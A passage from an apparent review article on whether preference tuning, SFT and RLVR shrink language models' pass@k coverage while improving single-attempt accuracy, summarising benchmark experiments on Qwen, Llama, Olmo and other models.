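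Nguyen and colleagues also describe a case similar to the geometry example, except that the reward was for correctness and no rater was involved. Qwen2.5-Math models answer some questions by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, and the models moved towards it during training. They also stopped writing code on the Minerva benchmark, where code had initially been more accurate. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Nguyen and colleagues report that pass@1 on Minerva rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

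## What experiments show after preference tuning

Most of the experiments described so far used verifiable rewards. Preference tuning should in theory lower coverage, because the optimum concentrates on the kind of answer that raters prefer. Slocum and colleagues therefore expect models tuned by RLHF or DPO to struggle with problems that need several different attempts. Few researchers have measured pass@k immediately before and after preference tuning, and their results include gains, losses and almost no change.

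### RLHF on a code model in 2022

In an early test from Anthropic's work on RLHF, Bai and colleagues took language models that they had fine-tuned on Python code from GitHub and applied their usual preference training for helpfulness and harmlessness. The preference data contained almost no code, because the crowdworkers had no instructions to test coding and most of them probably knew little about it. The experiment therefore tested whether preference tuning on ordinary conversation harms a skill that the conversations do not cover.

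On HumanEval, RLHF generally lowered pass@1 for the smaller models and raised it for the larger ones. Bai and colleagues then measured pass@k for their largest model, which has 52 billion parameters, before and after RLHF at seven values of k from 1 to 100. Because reinforcement learning tends to lower a model's entropy, they were concerned that the result would depend heavily on the sampling settings. Using the same temperature for both versions could have put the tuned one at a disadvantage at large k. They tried five temperatures from 0 to 1, each with two top-p settings, and used the best of the ten combinations for each version at each k.

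With these settings, the RLHF model scored higher than its starting checkpoint at every k, including 100, so there was no crossover. The gains were modest, however, and the starting checkpoint did slightly better than the RLHF model when Bai and colleagues prompted it with a couple of code examples. This fits their explanation that RLHF probably helped by making the model better at following instructions in general. When they added buggy code to the prompts, the RLHF model no longer beat its starting checkpoint, even after another search over temperatures.

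The result counts against any general rule that RLHF reduces coverage. It is weaker evidence about cases like the geometry example, in which raters favour a method that fails, because the raters in this experiment had compared hardly any programs. The preference model therefore had little basis for scoring one approach to a programming problem above another. The experiment is also more than four years old, and HumanEval's short functions are easy for current models.

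### Base and instruct models over thousands of samples

Wang, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation*, often found the opposite pattern. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, all open models, on three coding benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ consist of short programming problems with extra unit tests. The third benchmark was a set of LiveCodeBench competition problems dated between May and September 2024. They sampled at temperature 0.9 and top-p 0.95, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

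The instruct versions often scored far higher than the base versions with one sample per problem. With enough samples, the base versions of all three models matched or overtook them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. On LiveCodeBench, the researchers report this only for the DeepSeek family, although they compared base and instruct versions of both DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Llama-3.1-8B with up to 10,000 samples per problem.

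The exception on LiveCodeBench matters because the other two benchmarks are easier to saturate. If both versions of a model solve nearly every problem given enough samples, their curves must come close together, so the result is informative only if one curve overtakes the other. Pretraining data may also include solutions to older benchmarks, which a base model could memorise and reproduce in one of its many samples. LiveCodeBench reduces that risk by using recent problems.

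The comparison may also understate what the instruct versions can do. Wang, Cassano and colleagues chose a temperature of 0.9 after a coarse search and used it for every model. Bai and colleagues' worry applies here. If tuning has lowered an instruct model's entropy, its best temperature at k = 10,000 may be well above 0.9.

Instruct models have usually gone through SFT as well as preference tuning, and sometimes through reinforcement learning with other rewards. Wang, Cassano and colleagues think that base models do well because they were not trained to give a single strong response. They may be right, but we can't tell which stage of training made the difference by comparing only the first and last checkpoints.

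The same experiments show that a user can easily benefit from a base model's variety when some checking is possible. Programming problems often come with a few public tests. Wang, Cassano and colleagues discarded the programs that failed these tests and scored the rest on the full set of tests. With this filter, the base models almost always exceeded the pass@1 of their instruct versions.

Two hundred ordinary samples can greatly understate what a tuned model can solve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.3% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one sample and 55.6% with 200. In a method called PlanSearch, the model lists observations about a problem, combines them into plans and writes a program for each plan. With 200 of these programs, it solved 77.0% of the problems. This figure is not strictly a pass@200 because the programs are not independent samples, and each program took about six times as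 many tokens as an ordinary sample. But the model's weights had not changed, so it must already have been able to solve many problems that ordinary sampling missed.

A smaller experiment suggests why. GPT-4o-mini wrote five solution ideas for each of 75 problems that it solved sometimes but not always, and then 25 programs for each idea. The success rate for each idea tended towards either 0% or 100%. Drawing more programs from a bad idea adds little, and a model that keeps returning to the same bad idea will have a low pass@k even if it could carry out a better one. The tuned model in the geometry example is in this situation.

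### Which stage of training reduces diversity

Researchers need intermediate checkpoints to separate the effects of each post-training stage, but most developers do not publish them. The Allen Institute for AI released them for Olmo 3, an open model family. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses 13 of these checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, to track diversity from one stage to the next.

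Two of the Olmo 3 lines, Think and Instruct, go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The Think line's SFT data are about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct line starts from the Think line's SFT model and trains on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. In a third line, RL-Zero, the developers apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

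Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from mathematics to story writing, at temperature 0.6. They removed the reasoning traces and converted each final answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Their main measure of diversity is the average distance between the vectors of answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

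| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| RLVR | +4 | −5 |
| Remaining at the end | 38 | 34 |

SFT accounts for most of the loss of diversity in both the Think and Instruct lines. DPO removed a substantial amount only in the Instruct line, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line had little diversity left to remove by then. The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. These results make it risky to attribute the base–instruct differences in Wang, Cassano and colleagues' experiments to preference tuning, since SFT alone could have produced much of the narrowing.

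Outputs can become less diverse without any loss of coverage, however. Replacing sixteen differently worded wrong answers with sixteen copies of the right answer lowers diversity but raises pass@16 from 0 to 1. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. Less than 10% of the diversity loss remained on HumanEval, 38% on MBPP, between 57% and 64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following formatting instructions. The rest of the loss occurred because the model produced fewer varied wrong answers.

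They also report pass@16 at each stage, so the results before and after DPO can be compared directly. The algebra and geometry problems come from MATH, a set of competition problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Pass@16 (%) | Base | Instruct, after SFT | Instruct, after DPO | Think, after SFT | Think, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 75.6 | 83.2 | 81.6 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
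| Geometry | 50.3 | 61.0 | 54.9 | 59.5 | 61.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 28.5 | 24.0 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 13.8 |

SFT raised pass@16 on both kinds of mathematics while reducing diversity. On geometry, the Think model lost 46% of the base model's diversity during SFT and gained 9 points in pass@16. The gain may be exaggerated, because Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, while the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0.

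In the Instruct line, a measure of text diversity would not have predicted how DPO's effect on coverage differed across tasks. DPO reduced diversity by 46% on both algebra and geometry, but pass@16 fell by 6.1 points on geometry (about 29 of 479 problems) and by only 1.6 points on algebra (8 of 500). On GSM8K, pass@16 rose slightly, from 95.4% to 96.2%.

The geometry result is the clearest loss of coverage after DPO in these experiments, but greedy accuracy also fell, from 26.5% to 23.0%, so the result does not fit the usual account of a trade-off between coverage and single-answer accuracy. On algebra, greedy accuracy fell from 56.2% to 51.4%. DPO seems to have made this model somewhat worse at mathematics when it answers directly. The loss was temporary. After the RLVR stage that followed, greedy accuracy on geometry was 42.6% and pass@16 was 63.3%, above its level before DPO.

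On TruthfulQA, DPO lowered pass@16 in both lines, by 3.2 points for Instruct and 7.7 for Think. Greedy accuracy also fell. Majority voting was less accurate than greedy decoding for every model, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the models settling on the misconception each question was meant to test. If so, a narrower output distribution makes the error more consistent, and extra samples are less likely to include the right answer.

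### DPO on correct and incorrect answers

For problems with an answer key, a developer can build DPO pairs without asking people to choose the better answer, by sampling several answers and pairing a correct one with an incorrect one. Wang, Li and Lu (2024) did this in *Self-Training with Direct Preference Optimization Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with Flan-T5-Large, which has about 770 million parameters. They first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from GSM8K. They then sampled five solutions to each training question at temperature 0.7 and used DPO, with a β of 0.1, to train the model to prefer the correct solutions.

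After DPO, accuracy with one answer barely changed on 768 held-out questions, but pass@10 rose clearly. Wang, Li and Lu conclude that DPO made the solutions both better and more diverse. Their results don't distinguish between these two effects, because they used greedy decoding for the single answer and sampling for pass@10. For example, DPO could raise the probability of a correct sample from 0.05 to 0.10 on a question while the greedy answer stays wrong. Greedy accuracy would stay at 0, but pass@10 would rise from 0.40 to 0.65, even if the correct solutions were no more varied than before. They would have needed the average accuracy of single samples at temperature 0.7 to tell whether pass@10 gained more than pass@1.

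The DPO model also produced more distinct solutions for the next round of training, which again could come from higher accuracy, greater variety or both. That round starts over from the original model and trains it on the human-written solutions and the DPO model's correct solutions. The final accuracy on the GSM8K test set was 37.4%, compared with 35.6% for the same procedure without DPO. This result therefore measures how useful the DPO model was as a source of training data, not the DPO model's own accuracy.

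*Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) reports pass@k scores up to k = 64 for a DPO model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, sampled four answers per question at temperature 0.8, and labelled them with an automatic checker. DPO was a baseline for their own training method, WMSS. On the 2025 AIME, DPO had a pass@1 of 14.2% and WMSS 18.0%. DPO gained more from extra samples on all three benchmarks, but was still behind at k = 64 on the two harder ones. These gains show that the DPO model did not give the same answer every time. But comparing two trained models cannot show whether either gained or lost coverage relative to its starting checkpoint, and a model with a lower pass@1 also has more room to improve with sampling.

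A larger study, *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compares SFT and DPO checkpoints problem by problem. The researchers trained models to answer questions using Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. The model translates a question into constraints, runs Z3, revises the constraints if necessary and gives an answer. For SFT, the researchers kept a teacher model's attempts that reached the correct answer with meaningful use of Z3. For DPO, they paired these attempts with ones that failed or reached the correct answer with weak support from Z3.

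Models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters were tested on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts per problem. The results changed most for the smallest model.

| 4-billion-parameter model | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | All four attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 85.6% | 97.0% | 64.1% |
| After SFT | 96.0% | 99.5% | 89.2% |
| After DPO | 97.0% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

The SFT and DPO versions of this model solved almost the same problems. Both solved 7,213 at least once, the DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved another 8. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the DPO version alone solved 13 and the SFT version alone solved 8. For the largest model, those numbers were 7 and 0. DPO therefore made correct answers somewhat more consistent without a measurable loss of coverage at k = 4.

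Four attempts are too few to test for a loss at large k, and these scores leave almost no room for change. Many of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so a high pass@4 on them does not establish that the model can work out the answer. Four random guesses include the correct answer 68% of the time on a question with four options and 94% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

Ganguly and colleagues also tested versions of the 4-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems from five harder benchmarks. Pass@1 rose from 58.5% after SFT to 60.3% after DPO, while pass@4 rose from 71.5% to 71.8%, a difference of three problems. As a control, they replaced DPO with more SFT, using the same amount of computation, and measured a pass@1 of 59.1% and a pass@4 of 70.0%. The differences are small, but there is no sign that DPO reduces coverage more than additional SFT would.

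### Whether the source of the preferences matters

The results may conflict because the experiments used different criteria to choose the preferred answer in each pair. Training a model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones should raise the total probability of correct answers. Training on human taste can lower it when people prefer a wrong answer. The experiments that isolate preference tuning can be grouped by criterion to test this explanation. The Olmo 3 developers built many of their pairs a third way, by taking the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model.

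| Experiment | What made an answer preferred | Largest k | Change in pass@k at that k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 52B code model | Crowdworkers' choices, almost none about code | 100 | Modest gain |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Instruct line | Stronger model over weaker one, plus judgements by GPT models | 16 | −6.1 points on geometry, −1.6 on algebra, +0.8 on GSM8K, −3.2 on TruthfulQA |
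| Karouzos and colleagues, Think line | Stronger model over weaker one | 16 | +2.1 points on geometry, −0.6 on algebra, −7.7 on TruthfulQA |
| Wang, Li and Lu | Correctness | 10 | Clear gain |
| Ganguly and colleagues | Correctness and good use of Z3 | 4 | +0.1 to +0.3 points |

The results fit the explanation loosely. Neither experiment with pairs based on correctness found a loss, and the clearest losses followed training on other kinds of preference. Bai and colleagues found a gain at every k after training on human choices, but this is weak evidence against the explanation because those choices concerned conversation and were unlikely to teach the model to prefer a wrong approach to programming. The theory predicts the greatest harm from training on human preferences between solutions to the same problems on which pass@k is then measured, and none of the experiments in the table did this.

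The experiments with correctness pairs found no losses, but they measured pass@k only up to k = 4 or k = 10, so they could have missed losses on problems the model rarely solves. If tuning reduces a problem's success probability from 0.01 to zero, its pass@100 falls by 0.63, but its pass@4 falls by only 0.04 and its pass@10 by 0.10. A tuned model could lose many such problems and still score higher at k = 10 if it improved on easier ones.

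Such losses might be expected because a problem supplies a training pair only if the sampled answers include both a correct and an incorrect one. With five samples, as in Wang, Li and Lu's experiment, this happens 83% of the time when the success probability is 0.3, but only 5% of the time when it is 0.01. DPO on correctness pairs, like GRPO with small groups, therefore rarely trains on problems the model seldom solves. If interference between problems is what lowers coverage in RLVR, it could do the same here, and correctness pairs would protect only the problems that supply them.

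To separate these explanations, researchers could start from one checkpoint and one set of sampled answers, label pairs of these answers once by human preference and once by an answer key, and run DPO on each set of labels with the same β. They would then measure pass@k for k up to several hundred, using the best temperature for each model at each k. They would also need a control with additional SFT, like the one Ganguly and colleagues used, because the Olmo 3 results show that SFT can narrow a model's answers more than DPO does.

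## The view that tuning makes existing ability reliable

Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of twenty before tuning and in three out of five afterwards. Pass@1 on that problem rises from 0.05 to 0.6, but pass@64 was already 0.96 before tuning. One widely held view is that tuning improves reasoning mostly in this way. On this view, the starting checkpoint can already produce the correct answers if sampled many times, and tuning makes them more likely on the first attempt.

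If this view is right, the starting checkpoint, given enough attempts, should solve nearly everything the tuned model solves. The tuned model's solutions should also be ones the starting checkpoint could plausibly have written. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly on models trained with verifiable rewards. The results apply to preference tuning only to the extent that the preferences favour correct answers.

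### What repeated sampling uncovers

The first half of the argument comes from a study of sampling that was not designed to measure tuning. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3 instruct models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The problems included school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew from one to 10,000. On CodeContests, a competitive programming benchmark, the much smaller Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000.

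The best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub issues that a model has to resolve by editing a codebase so that its unit tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. Each attempt was a whole session of navigating and editing the code through a software framework. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. For 11.3% of the issues, the same solution could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, but removing those issues left the results similar.

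Brown and colleagues fitted many of their coverage curves with the formula

c ≈ exp(a k^b),

where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative constants. At k = 1 the formula gives exp(a), so a is the logarithm of pass@1. The constant b sets how fast the logarithm of coverage shrinks towards zero, the point at which coverage is complete. A curve of this form through the two SWE-bench Lite figures has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts that five attempts would solve 27% of the issues, and Brown and colleagues measured 29.6%. The formula is an empirical fit and does not always work. It describes Llama-3-8B-Instruct's results on formal proofs poorly, for example.

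Brown and colleagues also noticed that models from the same family have coverage curves of nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of k. The curves differ mainly in horizontal position, so a weaker model needs a roughly constant multiple of the stronger model's samples to make the same gain in coverage. If tuning only shifted a model's curve to the left, the tuned model would be ahead at every k, with no crossover.

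High coverage was of limited use without a way to recognise the correct samples. On 128 MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, accuracy with majority voting or reward-model selection rose at most from 40.5% to 41.4%. The samples contained a correct answer to almost every problem, but these methods missed it more than half the time. Tuning could close part of this gap by making correct answers common enough that no search is needed.

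### Better votes without better coverage

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, contains an early comparison of a model before and after reinforcement learning. The model had 7 billion parameters and had already gone through SFT. DeepSeek then trained it on questions from GSM8K and MATH. This training falls between RLHF and RLVR because the reward came from a learned reward model, which was itself trained on answers labelled by rule as correct or incorrect.

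At a temperature of 0.7, reinforcement learning improved majority voting on both benchmarks but did not improve pass@k. This would be expected if training raised the probability of correct answers that the model was already sampling. Suppose the correct answer to a problem has a probability of 0.3 before training and one wrong answer has 0.45, and training swaps the two probabilities. A majority vote over many samples then goes from almost always wrong to almost always right, while pass@64 remains practically 1.

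*DeepSeekMath* interprets the result the same way, as a boost to correct answers within the top k rather than an "enhancement of fundamental capabilities". It also offers a possible reason specific to its own training. The questions all came from the SFT data and the answers from ordinary nucleus sampling, so the model may have had little opportunity to find anything new.

### Base models that overtake their tuned versions

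Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the comparison across many more models and tasks, all with RLVR, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models with strong results on the AIME. For programming and mathematics with images, the starting checkpoints had already gone through instruction tuning or distillation.

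They sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. In the mathematics tests, each answer could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Both versions of a model got the same prompt, with no worked examples. This probably put the base models at a disadvantage, since evaluators usually show base models a few examples, and without them the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text.

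The tuned models were ahead at k = 1 on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its tuned version by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, the base models eventually overcame an initial deficit of up to about 30 points. Results in programming and visual mathematics followed the same pattern. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed on two smaller Qwen2.5 models that RLVR raised accuracy without raising pass@k at large k.

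Yue and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH to see how the scores change during a run. They used GRPO with 8 samples per problem and no KL penalty. The table gives their results on 821 held-out problems from the same source and on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
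|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The view best fits the first 150 steps, when pass@1 more than doubled on both sets and pass@256 changed by a point or less. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Tuning's effect on reliability is therefore partly separate from its effect on coverage, and a shorter run would have avoided most of the loss in coverage. The Omni-MATH scores at step 150 are identical to those Zhou reports for the same model, method and benchmark, so the two results should not count as independent confirmation.

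Yue and colleagues repeated the training with five other reinforcement-learning algorithms. Pass@256 on the held-out Omni-MATH problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7% for the six algorithms, close to the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, all six finished slightly above the base model. These figures support the claim that RLVR makes little difference to coverage while greatly improving single answers, but not a general claim that it narrows coverage from the outset.

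All six algorithms also left much of the base model's ability unused. Yue and colleagues measure this by subtracting the tuned model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. On the held-out problems, the difference is 41 to 45 points for every algorithm. If tuning works by making existing ability reliable, these runs did so for only a minority of the problems the base model could solve.

Other training changes did not remove the crossover. Drawing 32 samples per problem instead of 8 raised pass@128 slightly. Adding a weak KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Zhou found the opposite on problems the starting checkpoint rarely solved.

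### Whether the solutions were already there

Two models can have the same coverage and solve different problems, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each one solved. On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its tuned version solved 19, all among those 23. In a stretch of about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, a programming model solved 23 before RLVR and 20 afterwards, including only one that it hadn't solved before. On Minerva, tuning increased the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved, and reduced the number it solved occasionally.

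The second prediction concerns the solutions themselves. To test it, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of T tokens, it is

exp(−(1/T) × the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens).

Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, sampled 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the tuned model, and computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. Perplexity is 1 when a model predicts every token with certainty, and it is higher for less likely text. The perplexities of the tuned model's answers fell within the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the tuned model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

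This is weaker evidence than the lists of solved problems because it covers only two problems, and an average over tokens can hide a few decisive choices. Suppose the base model gives three tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.01 each, while the tuned model is nearly certain of them. Those three tokens make the answer a million times less likely under the base model, but they raise its perplexity by only 1.4%.

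However, such choices may be easy to supply from outside. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes work in which a short opening cue, such as "Alright" for the Qwen3 models, recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning. A single word can't teach a model mathematics, so if adding one is enough to produce a correct solution, the model must already have been able to write the rest.

A model can also reach a correct answer in mathematics through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the tuned model to 23 of 25. They repeated the check on the AIME after removing problems that a model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. There, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 5 of 6 problems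 (a seventh was too unclear to judge), and the tuned model to 4 of 6. Brown and colleagues had earlier checked 105 GSM8K solutions with correct answers and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them.

Sampling settings could also contribute to the difference, since a shared temperature can put a tuned model with lower entropy at a disadvantage at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the tuned model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, which took a temperature of 0.9 on AMC23, another set of competition problems. The tuned model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy accounts for only part of the difference. They tested only one matched temperature for each benchmark, which is less thorough than Bai and colleagues' search for the best temperature at each k.

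### What a stronger teacher adds

If pass@k at large k measures what a model can do, it should rise when a model learns something new. Yue and colleagues checked this with distillation, which is SFT on reasoning written by a stronger model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested, whereas the RLVR version outperformed the base model only at small k.

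This rules out one simple objection, that base models score so well at large k that no training could improve on them. But the comparison is not controlled, because the distilled and RLVR models learned from different problems. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) removed that difference by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problem set separately with SFT and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

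| Minerva | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | 63.2% |
| After SFT | 36.0% | 66.9% |
| After DAPO | 40.8% | 55.2% |

Across six mathematics benchmarks, SFT never reduced pass@256. DAPO reduced it on four and raised it on the two AIME sets, which have only 30 questions each. This fits the view that RLVR works with what the starting checkpoint already produces, since DAPO, unlike SFT, trains the model only on its own solutions. The comparison also shows that the training problems themselves do not cause the loss of coverage.

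### The invisible leash

The "leash" in Wu and colleagues' title is the limit that the starting checkpoint places on training, since RLVR can reinforce a correct answer only if the model samples it. Yue and colleagues add that text is a far larger space to search than the moves of a board game. A language model finds rewards only because pretraining has taught it what plausible answers look like, and answers that stray far from those patterns are mostly nonsense. Pretraining therefore also keeps the search near familiar solutions.

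A model gives every possible text some probability unless the sampler cuts it off, so what training can find depends on how probable a correct answer already is. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* suggests on its project page that, given millions of samples, training might find a correct answer with a probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000, but almost certainly not one in ten billion. Ordinary training runs are much smaller than that. If a run visits a problem 100 times and draws 8 samples each time, it has a 0.8% chance of drawing an answer whose probability is one in 100,000.

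Wu and colleagues compared each tuned model with its starting checkpoint, recording which problems both solved at least once, which only the tuned model solved, and which only the starting checkpoint solved. The problems covered mathematics, science, logic, programming and factual knowledge. The models had between 1,024 and 8,192 attempts at each problem.

| Tuned model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
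|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |

In all four cases, the starting checkpoint solved at least 98% of the questions the tuned model solved. Some of the changes are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may miss it in the next several thousand. If coverage had stayed the same, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, but the ProRL model had more than three times as many losses as gains.

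Training can make a model much more reliable at a task without changing which questions it can solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt, and its starting checkpoint 12%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both solved every question. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% with one attempt, but the starting checkpoint led by 40% to 30% with 1,024. ProRL stayed ahead on three other tasks at the largest number of samples tested. ProRL's training was unusually long, and other researchers regard such training as a way to add ability.

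Wu and colleagues found that the narrowing is easier to see in a model's final answers than in its wording. They computed the entropy of 32 final answers per question and, to measure variation in wording, the average entropy at each token. After ProRL training, accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4% and answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66, while token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52. High token entropy during training therefore does not guarantee that a model is still exploring different answers.

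*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) had reported the opposite result. It found that reinforcement learning improved its models' pass@k on LiveCodeBench at every k from 8 to 64, and that the tuned models were also ahead on the AIME. With 64 samples, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model solved four AIME problems that its starting checkpoint, a distilled model, did not. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting checkpoint more attempts, it solved three of the four within 1,024 samples and the last after 5,120. Both findings can be true, since a tuned model may lead at k = 64 and fall slightly behind at k = 8,192. There is a separate dispute about whether one success in 5,120 attempts should count as an ability.

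Yue and colleagues describe the tuned models' reasoning as bounded by the base model in their paper, but they claim less on their project page. There they say they have not shown that reinforcement learning cannot go further, and they leave open whether larger models and more training data would change the outcome. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, though they had begun comparing a far larger pair, DeepSeek-V3-Base and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Their tasks were also single-turn, so the model could not revise its work in response to feedback. They name longer interaction with an environment as one way training might produce something new.

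### Recalling facts

Reasoning problems leave doubt about what a model had already learned, because it may work out an answer it has never seen. But it can't deduce an isolated fact, such as the birthplace of an obscure author. If tuning improves its answers about facts that the tuning data did not mention, those facts were probably already in its weights.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this view in *Beyond Reasoning* by training three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions directly, without written reasoning. They trained the models with GRPO, using a larger language model to judge each answer correct or incorrect and rewarding the models accordingly. They removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, greedy accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, from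 22.8% to 36.9% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 21.4% to 34.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

With one or two samples, the tuned models often did as well as their starting checkpoints did with 16 or 32. The gap in pass@k between them narrowed substantially as k approached 256, so the starting checkpoints could usually produce the same facts, but only after many tries. Unlike in the mathematics experiments, the tuned models scored higher at small and medium k, with no reported crossover.

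Yang and colleagues also took test questions that the starting checkpoint got wrong with greedy decoding and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 samples. The tuned model answered about 52% of these questions correctly when the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times, about 84% when it had appeared at least 65 times, and between 6% and 13% when it had not appeared at all. The facts in this last group were not necessarily new to the model. An answer with a probability of 1% has a 28% chance of being absent from 128 samples, so a failure at k = 128 is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact.

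Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up only about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone achieved 83% of the full improvement. Training on an equal number of questions that the model already answered correctly in more than half of its samples achieved 31%. Correct answers to the hardest questions turned up occasionally during training, and GRPO reinforced them. This complicates Zhou's explanation of lost coverage, in which small groups contain too few rare successes to preserve them. On factual questions, at least, rare successes occurred often enough to drive most of the learning.

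The improvement varied by method and benchmark. DPO on a fixed set of answer pairs added between 0.3 and 1.5 points on Natural Questions, far less than GRPO, so these results provide little evidence about preference tuning. Majority voting over 32 samples from the starting checkpoints helped only marginally. On SimpleQA, a set of much harder questions, the starting checkpoints were right about 4% to 5% of the time, and reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain. That result would be expected under this view if the models had never learned most of those facts, although rewards may have been too rare for training to work.

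### Looking inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined a model's internal activations as well as its answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, many of which correspond to something recognisable in the text. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from its checkpoints during RLVR on mathematics, so that each feature had the same meaning throughout the run.

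Training substantially changed only a few features. The strengthened features were active on line breaks, arithmetic operators, the starts of new steps and the markers around mathematical notation. Du and colleagues then added these features to the starting checkpoint's activations, without training it further, and compared the results. "Strict" accuracy counts a correct answer only if it has the required format, while "lenient" accuracy ignores the format.

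| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| With the features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RLVR | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The intervention reproduced the gain from training. But most of that gain was in formatting, because the starting checkpoint often reached the right answer and failed to put it in the form the grader required. Lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points after RLVR, well within the margin of error. This supports the view that tuning makes existing ability reliable, but some of that ability is just the ability to format an answer. Any comparison that uses a strict grader can exaggerate how much reasoning improved.

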